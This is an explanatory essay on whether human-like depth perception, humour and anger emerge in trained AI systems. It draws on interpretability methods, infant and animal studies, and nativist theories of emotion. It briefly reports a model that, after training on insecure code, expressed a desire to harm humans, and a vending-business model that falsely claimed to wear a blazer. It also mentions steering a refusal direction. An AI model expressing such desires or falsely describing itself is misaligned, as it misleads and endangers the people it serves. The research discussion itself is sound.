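# Whether human-like perception, humour and anger emerge in trained AI systems without being designed in

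## What it means for a trait to emerge without design

Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a network until the network's outputs fit a goal or a large body of examples. Some of these systems behave in ways that resemble human perception and emotion. Vision networks estimate how far away things are in a photograph. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make jokes and sometimes sound exasperated. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that Claude often appears to express frustration when it struggles with a task, although nobody explicitly trained it to.

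Evolution built at least some of the mechanisms behind human perception, humour and anger. Trained networks have no such evolutionary history, and researchers disagree about whether they can develop comparable traits without anyone intending it. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to perceive, react or behave in a certain way under certain conditions. An *emergent trait* is one that researchers find in a trained system even though its developers neither programmed it nor set it as a training target.

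### Depth, amusement and anger as inputs and effects

"Can a machine get angry?" is hard to test as it stands. Listing what triggers anger in a person and what changes as a result makes it easier, because much of the list can apply to a machine with no face or pulse.

People can judge distance in a flat photograph, for example, by using a few cues: near objects hide parts of far ones, parallel edges converge, texture grows finer, and haze dulls contrast. They use this judgement to say which of two cars is nearer, to see the far one as a full-sized car and not a toy, and to estimate roughly how far they would have to walk to reach it. To test for the same ability in a network, an experimenter would look for internal activity that tracks distance even when size, colour and position are held constant, and for outputs that change when only a depth cue changes.

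Researchers agree less on what triggers amusement. Warren, Barsky and McGraw reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), that people laugh when something strikes them as wrong and acceptable at once. *Play-mirth theory* (Hatzithomas, 2024) relays the objection that if breaking a rule of language were enough to amuse, everyday speech would be constantly funny. Hatzithomas proposes two conditions: a person must quickly go from seeing something as serious to seeing it as less serious, and that shift must fit what the person wants at the time. A professor who lectures with an open zip meets the first condition. Hatzithomas's evidence comes from two online experiments with 104 and 150 undergraduates, which is thin support for a general theory, but the rival accounts agree that amusement depends on how a person interprets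 an event and not on surprise alone. Amusement brings a short burst of pleasure and usually laughter, and it wears out with repetition. Laughter alone is a poor sign of amusement because, as *Relaxed vigilance* points out, laughter and humour can each occur without the other. A chatbot typing "haha" is therefore very weak evidence that it is amused. It would be stronger evidence if the chatbot responded differently to funny things and merely unexpected ones, and if a joke changed what it did next.

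*The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) describes anger more exactly, as a system for bargaining over how others treat us. Its central quantity is the welfare tradeoff ratio, the smallest ratio of benefit to oneself over cost to another person at which one will impose the cost. Someone whose ratio toward a colleague is 1/2 will impose a cost of 2 on the colleague to gain 1, but not a cost of 9 to gain 4. On this theory, anger starts when another person's conduct reveals a lower ratio than the angry person feels entitled to. It should grow when the harm is large, when the offender gained little from it, and when the offender knew whom the act would hurt. Unlike most unpleasant emotions, anger draws the person toward the offender. The angry person demands an explanation, raises their voice, argues, withholds help and occasionally becomes violent. A sincere apology typically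 ends the anger, even without compensation.

The predictions about what triggers anger held up when Sell and colleagues tested them in six cultures, one of them a foraging community in Amazonian Ecuador. But the participants in these 23 experiments judged written scenarios rather than being provoked themselves, so a language model that had only read a lot about anger could give the same answers. Testing a machine for the disposition itself would mean checking whether deliberate slights change its behaviour more than accidents do, whether the change is directed at the offender and continues in later exchanges, and whether an apology reverses it.

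### How training works

An artificial neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers that stand for pixels or pieces of text, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through further layers that do much the same. The intermediate results are called activations. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random.

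Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. If a language model gives probability *p* to the word that in fact comes next, its loss on that word is −log *p*, so a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. Calculus then yields, for every weight *w*, the slope of the loss *L*: how much *L* would rise if *w* grew slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way,

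*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Developers choose the layout of the network, the loss and the data, and the procedure settles the weights. In the words of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

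Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum discussions. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant or an agent, using example conversations and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, a person or a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the model has no correct answer to copy, it can pick up any habit that raises the score, including habits nobody thought of.

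Many settings of the weights would fit the same data about equally well. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to some of those settings rather than others.

### Degrees of design

"Designed in" covers a range of cases. At one end, engineers program the trait directly. The robot Kismet, which Moss (2016) discusses in *Genes, affect, and reason*, had programmed versions of several emotions. Its artificial disgust consisted of signalling that it rejected an unwanted stimulus. Moss considers artificial emotions of this kind emotions in name only. Developers can also train a system to have the trait without specifying the mechanism. For example, they can train a network to perceive depth by using photographs paired with measured distances, or train a model to make jokes by rewarding funny replies.

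In other cases the trait comes from the training data, without anyone asking for it. Language models learn from text written by people, which is full of jokes and quarrels. People also took the photographs used to train vision models, mostly while standing upright on the ground, so things low in the frame tend to be near. The developers may have collected this data for quite different purposes. Architecture can introduce a trait even less visibly. Many vision networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image, which saves computation and helps the network recognise an object wherever it appears. Such a network compares each patch with its surroundings from the start, and this might give it some human-like sensitivity to contrast, though the engineers didn't intend it.

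Under the definition above, traits that come from the data or the architecture are emergent, while programmed traits and training targets are not. Some emergent traits are more surprising than others. Angry sentences in the output need no deep explanation if millions of pages of training text contain angry people, but anger in a system trained without any human text would need one.

### Three routes to an undesigned trait

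On the *task-demand route*, a trait arises because any good solution to the training task needs it or produces it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a text that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model cannot reliably continue the solution without some grasp of the algorithm for long multiplication, so training it to predict text also pushes it to learn arithmetic. Predicting moves in varied chess games likewise requires a grasp of the rules. Depth perception plausibly arises this way too, since information about distance would help a network predict how a scene will look from a step to the left.

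In the *imitation route*, a model acquires human traits from data that humans made. A model that learns to predict what people write also learns to reproduce their characteristics, including ones that serve no purpose in a machine. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie, although the task did not require it to have a body or clothes.

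Later training can also create, strengthen or weaken a trait (the *post-training route*). Marks and colleagues list a sense of humour among the characteristics that post-training refines. Post-training can have effects well beyond what the trainers intended. In one line of experiments that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the model then expressed a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code.

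The routes overlap in practice. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, observe that frustrated customers phrase things differently from satisfied ones, so keeping track of a customer's frustration helps a model predict their next sentence. The prediction task favours this trait, but only because humans wrote the text. Comparing systems can partly separate the routes. If a trait is already present in the base model, post-training did not create it. If it also appears in systems trained without human data, imitation cannot fully explain it.

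### Reading a network and changing it

Several explanations often fit the same behaviour, so researchers also examine a network's internal activations. A *probe* is a simple model that tests whether those activations contain a particular piece of information. To probe for depth, a researcher feeds the network many photographs in which the distances are known, records the activations *h* at some layer, and fits a formula such as *ŷ* = *Wh* + *b* that uses *h* to predict distance. If the formula also works on new photographs, the activations contain information about distance.

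A network may contain information that it doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes three whole numbers *i*, *j* and *k* and computes three intermediate values: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The last step passes on *i* + *j* + *k* and multiplies the other two values by zero. A probe will recover *i* + *j* perfectly from inside the network, but changing that value can't change the output. A probe may also pick up something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and a sufficiently flexible one can find patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes, along with a control in which the researcher assigns the labels at random. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its success on the real ones means little.

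Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses the information. In a *steering* experiment, they add a direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model is running, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and observe how the output changes. They often compute *v* by averaging the activations over one set of cases and subtracting the average over a contrasting set. Researchers have used requests that a model refuses and matched requests that it grants to find a direction that strongly raises or lowers the model's tendency to refuse. They can also remove the information, but an unchanged output is then only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, because the network may hold the same information in a second place.

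Probing and intervention can give different results in real models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two systems that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe found informative activity, and intervening along a single direction there worked. A probe also found informative activity in the part of BAGEL that handles understanding, but intervening along one direction or a larger set of them had no spatially selective effect, because the information was entangled with the model's general capacity. Even when steering works on one task, the same direction may fail on another, and steering can disturb several things at once. A successful experiment is therefore good evidence of influence but poor evidence of how the mechanism works.

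### Representing, expressing, being governed, feeling

Disputes over whether a model "is angry" often conflate four claims. The weakest is that the model *represents* anger, meaning that its activations carry information about it. The anger may well be someone else's. For example, representing a writer's anger can help a model predict the rest of a furious letter. Probes provide evidence about whether a model represents anger.

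A system *expresses* a trait when its outputs look like those of a person who has it, but very different machinery can produce similar outputs. The essay *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* describes a pawn sacrifice by IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996, which the chess champion Garry Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found it by searching a vast number of positions and evaluating each one with a fairly crude method. Its programmers understood the code in detail, and nothing in it corresponded to inspiration or a love of the game.

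A further claim is that the trait *governs* the system, meaning that an internal state changes what the system goes on to do much as the trait would in a person. Steering can provide evidence for this, but researchers disagree about how much is enough. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term *functional emotions* when a model behaves like a person under an emotion and internal representations of emotion concepts (directions called emotion vectors) drive the behaviour. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, set a stricter standard. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a whole episode. Goldenberg and Gross would want to see a sustained reorganisation of that sort in a machine, beyond a shift in the probability of the next word. The looser standard is often enough for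 predicting what a model will do, but the stricter one is closer to what people ordinarily mean by getting angry.

The question of emergence without design concerns representation, expression and governance, none of which implies that the system *feels* anything. Some philosophers doubt that anger even requires feeling. Vaidya (2024) argues in *Can machines have emotions?* that a certain kind of judgement is essential to anger and that feeling is not. Probes and steering show what information a network holds and what that information does, but Zare (2026) notes in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that an internal feature can influence behaviour without producing any experience. A model's statements about its feelings are no better as evidence, because a system that learned from human writing would produce them whether or not it had any feelings.

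## What infants, animals and untrained networks have before learning

Human depth perception, laughter and anger depend partly on inheritance and partly on experience, and researchers have long argued about the proportions. *Nativism* is the view that much of the mind depends on innate, specialised structure as well as general learning. Carruthers defends a version of it in *Innateness in Mind*, where he uses "innate" to mean "unlearned". An innate trait can still change. Infants recoil from bitter tastes, for example, but people can come to enjoy them. It can also appear long after birth, through maturation. Nativists and their opponents both accept some innate structure, because a creature must already have some ability to learn before it can learn anything. They disagree about whether the mind has a few general learning mechanisms or many specialised ones, each for one kind of subject.

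Carruthers infers that a trait is innate from a combination of evidence: natural selection would plausibly have favoured it, it develops reliably in very different surroundings, and it appears early, when an infant has had little chance to learn it. Experimenters can test for early appearance by controlling what a young animal sees. They can go further with an artificial network, because they choose every training image and can examine the network before it has seen any.

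### Depth, movement and wariness of drops

Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk of Cornell University built the best-known test of early depth perception in the late 1950s. Their *visual cliff* was a large sheet of glass with a narrow board across the middle. A patterned surface lay directly under the glass on the shallow side and well below it on the deep side, so there seemed to be a drop, though an animal could walk safely on either side. Academy 4SC's *Visual Cliff Experiment* gives the counts for 36 crawling infants between six and fourteen months old. Nine never left the board. The other 27 crawled onto the shallow side when a parent coaxed them, and only three of them also crawled over the deep side. But infants of that age have had at least six months of visual experience, so they may have learned to see depth. Chicks, lambs and young goats can walk very soon after birth, and none of them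 crossed the deep side, according to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)*.

Gibson and Walk also tested animals raised in the dark. Spelke (2023) recounts in *Eleanor Jack Gibson* that dark-raised rats avoided the deep side just as other rats did. Dark-raised kittens walked over both sides alike on their first day of testing, but after some days in the light they all avoided the drop. Nothing bad had ever happened to them on the deep side, so their experience there should have taught them, if anything, that it was safe. Kittens therefore need time in the light before they avoid drops, but they do not need to fall first.

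In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens need only light to learn to respond to depth, or must also move about. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had spent their first eight to twelve weeks in darkness. Each pair spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, and a pivoting bar carried its partner round in a small gondola. Both kittens saw much the same thing, but only the walker controlled what it saw. After about thirty hours on average, the walkers stretched out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, and they chose the shallow side of the visual cliff every time. The passengers did not reach out, and they chose a side at random. After two days of free movement in a lit room, they did as well as the walkers. The tests cannot show whether the passengers had been unable to see depth or had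 seen it but been unable to use it to guide their legs.

Human infants are born without *stereopsis*, the perception of depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes, and develop it later. *The onset of binocular function in human infants* (1983) describes recordings of the brain's electrical response to moving random dots in which only the match between the two eyes' images changed. No newborn responded, although the same newborns responded to a comparable pattern that did not require both eyes. Among infants tracked from the age of five to seven weeks onward, the median age at the first response was 91 days, and the earliest was 54 days.

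Two-eyed vision seems to start on a timetable that depends little on experience, but it cannot last without experience. Braddick reports in *Binocularity in infancy* that it normally begins between 10 and 16 weeks, even in infants whose eyes point in different directions, but deteriorates if the two eyes don't receive matching images. The risk peaks at about three and a half months of age and continues until at least four and a half years. Surgeons therefore try to operate early on infants with an inward-turning eye. The advice cited in *Stereopsis outcome in refractive accommodative esotropia successfully aligned by full hypermetropic correction* is to operate before six to eight months.

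Infants may get depth from their own movement at about the same age. Kellman and Arterberry (2006) describe an experiment in which 14-week-olds detected motion as slow as 0.32 degrees of visual angle per second when it was linked to their own movement. An earlier study had put the threshold at about 4 degrees per second for 12-week-olds watching patterns that moved independently of them. The visual system may be more sensitive to tiny shifts that accompany self-movement because it treats them as signs of distance, not as moving objects. The earlier study's method, which measures which of two displays an infant prefers to look at, may also underestimate what infants can see.

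*The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews evidence that infants' depth perception is well developed two or three months before they become wary of drops. In one study, an experimenter lowered six-month-olds who could not yet crawl towards each side of a visual cliff. The infants put out their arms to meet the shallow side but not the deep one, so they could tell the two apart, yet they landed quite happily on their bellies on the deep side. Mothers report that infants who have just begun to crawl will plunge off beds and changing tables, and that they start to avoid edges two to four weeks later. Learning from painful falls does not explain the change, because the number of falls an infant has had predicts avoidance weakly or not at all.

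Anderson and colleagues favour a balance-based explanation of infants' wariness of heights. When people move forward, the texture of nearby surfaces streams past at the edges of their view, and they use this flow to stay steady. Infants start to rely on it once they move themselves. At the edge of a drop, the nearest surface is suddenly far away, so the flow almost stops and the infant feels unstable. To test this, researchers randomly assigned infants who could not yet crawl either to drive a small motorised cart with a joystick or to go without one. On a visual cliff, the drivers' heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides than the other infants' did. The drivers also swayed more when the side walls of a small room moved past them, and this greater reliance on flow statistically accounted for the effect on heart rate. A few weeks of driving a cart thus helped to produce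 a fear that might seem inherited.

Some researchers doubt that the infants are afraid at all. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that they avoid the edge because they perceive that they cannot get down it, and that studies have confused avoidance with fear. Infants also respond to their mothers' expressions. *Decisions at the Brink* describes an experiment with an apparent drop of 30 centimetres, in which 74% of twelve-month-olds crossed when their mothers looked happy and none did when their mothers looked frightened, though it adds that the design had several problems. If a robot stops at the top of the stairs, there is even less reason to think it is afraid.

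### Laughter and anger with nobody to copy

Researchers cannot raise a child without faces to look at, but they can study children who are unable to see or hear. In the 1960s and 1970s, the Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed children who had been deaf and blind from birth or soon after. They smiled and laughed during play and cried when hurt. When angry, they frowned, clenched their teeth and stamped their feet. The children could have learned something by touching other people's faces, and adults may have encouraged some expressions more than others. However, touch alone seems unlikely to have taught them the whole rhythm of a laugh.

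Later studies used larger groups and finer measurements. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham compared the faces of judo competitors at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games just after they had won or lost a medal match. Athletes blind from birth moved almost the same facial muscles as sighted athletes in the same situation. In 2008 Maja Makagon and colleagues recorded laughter from 19 students profoundly deaf from birth and 23 who could hear. The deaf students laughed somewhat more quietly and for longer, but otherwise the sounds were very similar. Imitation can't easily explain either result. However, both studies concern the form of the expression, and people may still learn much of what they laugh at even if the laugh itself is inherited.

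Other mammals have something that resembles laughter. Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf found in the late 1990s that young rats chirp at around 50 kilohertz, far above the range of human hearing, when they play, and chirp even more when a person tickles them. The rats sought out the hand that tickled them and learned tasks with tickling as the only reward. They chirped less when they smelled a cat. Panksepp and Burgdorf also bred rats selectively for how much they chirped, and the lines differed markedly within a few generations, so the tendency is partly heritable. Researchers dispute whether the chirping counts as laughter, since rats also chirp when they expect food or a mate. The chirps are good evidence that rats inherit a response to play, but not that they find anything funny in the sense of suddenly seeing a serious matter as less serious.

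Researchers have argued longer about anger. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed that humans share a small set of basic emotions, including anger, each with its own evolved pattern of expression and bodily change. His best-known evidence came from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, many of whom had had very little contact with outsiders. In a 1971 study, Ekman and Wallace Friesen told 189 adults and 130 children short stories, such as one about a man whose child had died, and asked them to pick the matching face from two or three photographs. They mostly chose the faces that Americans would have chosen, though the adults had trouble telling fear from surprise.

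The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that emotions are not built in as separate units. On her account, the brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, which people experience as feeling pleasant or unpleasant, worked up or calm. They interpret that state using concepts learned from their culture, so a racing heart can become anger on one occasion and excitement on another. She holds that infants have the bodily feelings from the start but must learn the concept of anger.

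She criticises the older evidence partly for its method, because people who must choose among two or three photographs can often find the right one by elimination. In 2014 Maria Gendron, Barrett and two colleagues let Himba people in a remote part of Namibia sort photographs of posed faces into piles however they liked. Their piles did not follow Ekman's categories, though those of American participants came closer. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review, Barrett and four colleagues also pointed out that adults scowl in only about 30% of episodes of anger, and often scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating.

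These findings seriously challenge the idea that every emotion has its own fixed facial expression, but they do much less to explain why a child who has never seen or heard anyone laugh still laughs. The evidence for inborn structure is therefore stronger for laughter, and for a general capacity for distress and pleasure, than for anger as a single unit. For machines, Ekman's view implies that a network has no counterpart to the evolved programme for anger unless training happens to create one. If Barrett is right, a network could learn the concept of anger, which is a large part of the emotion, from human writing, but it would still have no body to regulate.

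### Chicks and networks with the same upbringing

Comparisons between animals and networks are usually unfair, because the two have had very different experiences. Justin Wood of Indiana University and his colleagues have tried to fix this with newly hatched chicks, which can walk on their first day and need no parental care. In the 2013 experiment they use as a benchmark, chicks hatched in the dark and then lived alone in plain chambers with a display screen at each end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual shape that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Young chicks imprint on, or become attached to, a conspicuous object they see early on, normally their mother. These chicks imprinted on the shape.

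In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and a new object of the same size and colour on the other. The familiar object appeared from twelve ranges of viewpoint, eleven of which the chick had never seen. The new object appeared from the viewpoint at which the chick had first seen the familiar one. Pixel by pixel, the new object was therefore usually the closer match to what the chick remembered, and a chick that merely compared images would have gone to the wrong screen. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% when their object appeared from the familiar viewpoint and 69% when it appeared from new ones, where chance was 50%. The chicks could recognise an object from angles at which it looked quite different, an ability called *view-invariant recognition*.

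Chicks also keep some expectations that their experience contradicts. One is *object permanence*, the expectation that a thing continues to exist when it is out of sight. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), sixteen chicks grew up in similar chambers. Some saw a virtual world in which objects never passed behind one another, and others saw one in which a hidden object always reappeared in the wrong place. Both groups behaved as if hidden objects stayed where they had gone out of sight. If the second group had learned only from the statistics of their surroundings, they should have expected hidden objects to reappear elsewhere.

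In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised simulated agents in a "digital twin" of the chicks' chamber, built in a video-game engine. Each agent had a camera and a small neural network that turned the camera's images into movement. It could go forwards or backwards and turn. The agents learned by reinforcement from an internal reward for novelty, with no reward for approaching the object. The researchers tried three formulas for the novelty reward. In one, the reward was larger when the agent had failed to predict what it would see next. Each of the 312 agents spent a million time steps in the chamber, after which the researchers froze its weights and gave it the chicks' tests.

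Some of the agents did develop a preference for the object, but the chicks were far more consistent, as the results show:

| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new views | 87% | 5% |

A further 21% of the agents preferred the wrong object, the one that looked more like the remembered image. Pak and colleagues conclude that the machines tended towards view-dependent recognition, but roughly three-quarters of the agents showed no reliable preference. The behaviour may also only superficially resemble imprinting. The rocking object was the most varied thing to look at in a plain chamber, so an agent that sought novelty had a reason to approach it even without attachment. The results also depended on the reward formula. Under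 one of the three formulas, the agents spent exactly half their time near the object, as they would have by chance.

A second line of experiments had much more favourable results. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained vision transformers on camera images from an agent that moved around the virtual chamber. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Unlike the convolutional networks described earlier, which apply the same small filter everywhere, it has little information about how images are laid out built into its design. Developers usually train vision transformers on millions of photographs, but Pandey and colleagues used 80,000 images for each rearing condition, or about two and a quarter hours of video.

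The networks got no labels. They learned from time, on the principle that two views a fraction of a second apart probably show the same thing. If *s*(*t*, *k*) is the similarity between the network's internal descriptions of frames *t* and *k*, the loss for frame *t* is

*L*ₜ = −log { [exp(*s*(*t*, *t*+1)/τ) + exp(*s*(*t*, *t*+2)/τ)] / Σₖ exp(*s*(*t*, *k*)/τ) },

where the sum runs over all the other frames in the batch and τ is a constant, here 0.5. The loss falls when a frame's description becomes more like those of the next two frames and less like the rest. Nothing in the formula mentions objects or space. When Pandey and colleagues then tested whether the networks' activations distinguished the two objects from unfamiliar viewpoints, the networks did as well as the chicks or better. Lee and colleagues had already obtained a similar result with convolutional networks.

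These networks succeeded where the agents failed partly because the tests were different. A chick had to walk to the right screen, but the networks never had to act on what they had learned. Instead, the experimenters fitted a probe using thousands of images with labels for both objects. No chick received labels, and none had seen the second object before the test. When Pandey and colleagues replaced the probe with a classifier that needed no labels, it still scored above chance. That comparison is fairer, but the result is weaker. The agents were also trained to seek novelty rather than to link successive views. Pak and colleagues note that networks like those in their agents can learn view-invariant features from such images.

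Whether the networks needed more data than a chick depends on how one counts. Pandey and colleagues assume that a brain learns from about ten images a second and that a chick sleeps half the time. On those assumptions, a chick sees roughly 430,000 images on its first day, many more than the network's 80,000. But the network saw each image a hundred times, or eight million presentations in total, while the chick saw about three million images in its whole week with the object. These totals are similar in size, so the complaint that networks need thousands of times more data than animals does not hold for this task.

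Lee, Pak and Wood (2021), in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained without labels could predict chicks' performance under each test condition about as well as networks trained with labels. However, these networks had trained on both objects from all twelve viewpoints, much more than any of the chicks had seen.

Researchers have trained networks on video from head cameras worn by young children. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake used about 200 hours of video, without labels, that one child's camera had recorded over two years. In 2024 they reported that the best of these networks reached on average 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Video from two other children gave much the same result. In 2023 Saber Sheybani and colleagues found that networks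 learned best when they began with video from the youngest infants, whose view is simple and changes slowly. Bria Long and colleagues assembled a larger collection in 2024 and found that performance rose with the amount of video but stayed below that of networks trained on curated pictures.

General learning can evidently extract a lot from what a child sees, but these experiments do not exclude the influence of what the child was born with. A child turns towards faces, moving things and whatever its hands are holding, and the camera turns with it. A network that learns from the video benefits from the child's choices about where to look, some of which may be innate.

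### What a network contains before training

The weights of an untrained network are random, but its layout is not, and some researchers have tested whether the layout alone produces human-like properties. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology reported *number-selective* units in an untrained convolutional network. They showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots. Because more dots usually means more ink, they kept the total area of the dots constant in some sets of pictures, and the area over which the dots were spread constant in others. They called a unit number-selective if its response depended on the number of dots but not on which set the picture came from. Several per cent of the units in the last convolutional layer were number-selective. Each responded most to a particular number and less to numbers further away, much as some neurons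 in monkeys do.

In one layer, some units respond more as dots are added and others respond less. Random connections combine these responses in varying proportions, so some units in the next layer respond most to an intermediate number of dots.

Seungdae Baek and colleagues, from the same group, found *face-selective* units in a similar network, also in 2021. They counted a unit as face-selective if its average response was reliably higher to faces than to other things, such as hands, flowers and chairs. When they searched for the image that would excite these units most, they got something that looked roughly like a face. They also found units selective for objects other than faces. Faces have a distinctive arrangement of light and dark, and among tens of thousands of random combinations of filters, some will happen to respond to it. Some will also happen to respond to objects for which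 nobody suspects an innate detector.

Selective units alone do not give a network a working ability. Both groups showed that the units carried enough information to compare numbers or detect faces, but only by training a classifier on the units' responses. The untrained network had no output that meant "more dots" or "face". It is also doubtful that such units help a network learn. In 2023 Percy Mistry and colleagues trained a brain-inspired network to judge numbers and then disabled the units that had been number-selective before training. These units were not critical to the trained network's representation of number, because training had reorganised the tuning of the whole network. Pandey and colleagues also tested vision transformers that had seen none of the images from the chick chamber, and these performed worst of all, despite having the same architecture as the successful networks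 and the same help from a trained classifier.

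## Arguments that humour and anger need inherited machinery

A network that processes enough camera scenes might learn to infer distance, because distance is a property of the scene itself. But whether a remark is insulting or funny depends on who hears it and what that person cares about. Some nativists use this difference to argue that general learning alone could never produce motives and emotions such as anger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drawn similar conclusions about machines.

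### Why experience cannot teach a learner what to value

Older arguments for innate ideas mostly concerned knowledge. Noam Chomsky argued, for instance, that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without some inborn structure for it. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005; Clark Barrett, not the Lisa Feldman Barrett who criticised Ekman) accept this argument but explain why it did not convince everyone. Speech contains the patterns of grammar, so an opponent can always reply that some undiscovered learning mechanism will find them. Language models have since strengthened that reply because they learn grammar from text, though from far more language than any child hears.

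Tooby and colleagues base their argument about motivation on David Hume's point that facts alone never settle what ought to happen. An animal has to rank outcomes to act, but its sensory input contains no ranking. A human infant is something to care for in its mother's eyes, a meal to a predator, a home to a louse and an obstacle to a beetle. A procedure that only finds patterns in its input therefore cannot find the ranking there. At least some of it must come from the animal's make-up, which natural selection shaped.

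Tooby and colleagues argue that an animal could not derive all its values from a single built-in one, because different parts of life need incompatible standards. Flavour, for example, is a useful standard for choosing food but not for choosing friends. From this they infer that humans have many separate motivational systems, including one for provocations. They also count "funny" and "irritating" among the labels that such systems attach to events. Each system needs some way to pick out what it values, so innate motives require innate concepts. These concepts can be very crude. An inherited preference for staying away from snakes needs only a cue that snakes usually give off, and experience can fill in the rest.

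Tooby and colleagues cite a 1960s survey in which children in American cities rarely feared cars, stoves or stairs, which do injure them, but often feared snakes, spiders and the dark. A learner that only tracked local dangers should have shown the opposite pattern. But people may inherit something simpler than a fear. A commenter on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, an essay discussed below, describes more recent research in which people merely pay extra attention to snake-like and spider-like shapes, and so have more chances to learn to fear them. Infants' wariness of drops likewise turned out to depend on moving about.

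The conclusion that some values must be built in is sound but modest. Tooby and colleagues write that the real debate is over how large the core of built-in values has to be. An artificial network has a core too, because developers give it a loss or reward that ranks its outputs. Tooby and colleagues also accept that animals come to value things that lead to what they already value. Anger and amusement need inherited machinery only if they belong to the core and a learner could not derive them in this way. Showing this takes a detailed account of what the machinery would have to do, not just a list of provocations.

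### Anger as a bargaining programme

Aaron Sell worked out such an account with Tooby and Cosmides in 2009, as the *recalibration theory* of anger. It is the source of the bargaining view described earlier. An offender who knowingly gains a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to the victim reveals a welfare tradeoff ratio of at most *b*/*c*. If *r* is the lowest ratio the victim will accept from this person, anger starts when

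*b*/*c* < *r*.

The victim can then threaten to harm the offender or withdraw help. Anger has served its function when the offender's ratio rises, and the theory is named after this recalibration.

On this theory *r* should depend on bargaining power, so people who can do more harm or offer more benefits should feel entitled to better treatment and get angry more easily. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides found this pattern in American students. Stronger men reported being more prone to anger and more successful in conflicts, and women who considered themselves attractive reported much the same. Stronger men also favoured the use of military force more, although one man's strength makes no difference to a modern war. The researchers took this as a sign that the programme evolved in small groups, where a man's strength affected who won a fight.

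The correlations fit a learned disposition nearly as well. A strong boy who discovers that shouting gets results will shout more, and he may apply the same lesson to foreign policy without any inherited tendency to do so. The theory is useful here mainly because it specifies the machinery required. A system with this kind of anger must estimate what the offender gained, what the offender knew and how much weight the offender should have given the system's interests. It also needs a way to put pressure on the offender and a reason to care about the result.

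### A proposed circuit for laughter

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has described a much simpler mechanism for laughter. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem learns from experience during the animal's lifetime, rather like an artificial network that starts with random weights. The steering subsystem, which Byrnes places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits.

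Byrnes's *A Theory of Laughter*, last revised in 2024, puts laughter in the steering subsystem. He starts from the old idea that laughter is a play signal. Young animals practise fighting by play-fighting, which could easily turn into a real fight, so it helps if each can signal that it isn't serious. The circuit he proposes has two conditions:

1. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive some evidence that the situation is high-stakes, for example dangerous. These are signals that would normally raise the heart rate.
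2. At the same time they receive stronger evidence that the situation is low-stakes, from signals that would normally calm the body down.

When both conditions hold, the animal gives its play signal and feels more energetic and less worried. Byrnes would give the same account for rats.

Tickling is the easiest case. An unexpected touch on a vulnerable spot such as the neck startles the body, which meets the first condition, and being among friends meets the second. People can't tickle themselves because their own touch doesn't startle them. If the tickling becomes too intense, alarm outweighs the evidence of safety and the person pushes the hand away.

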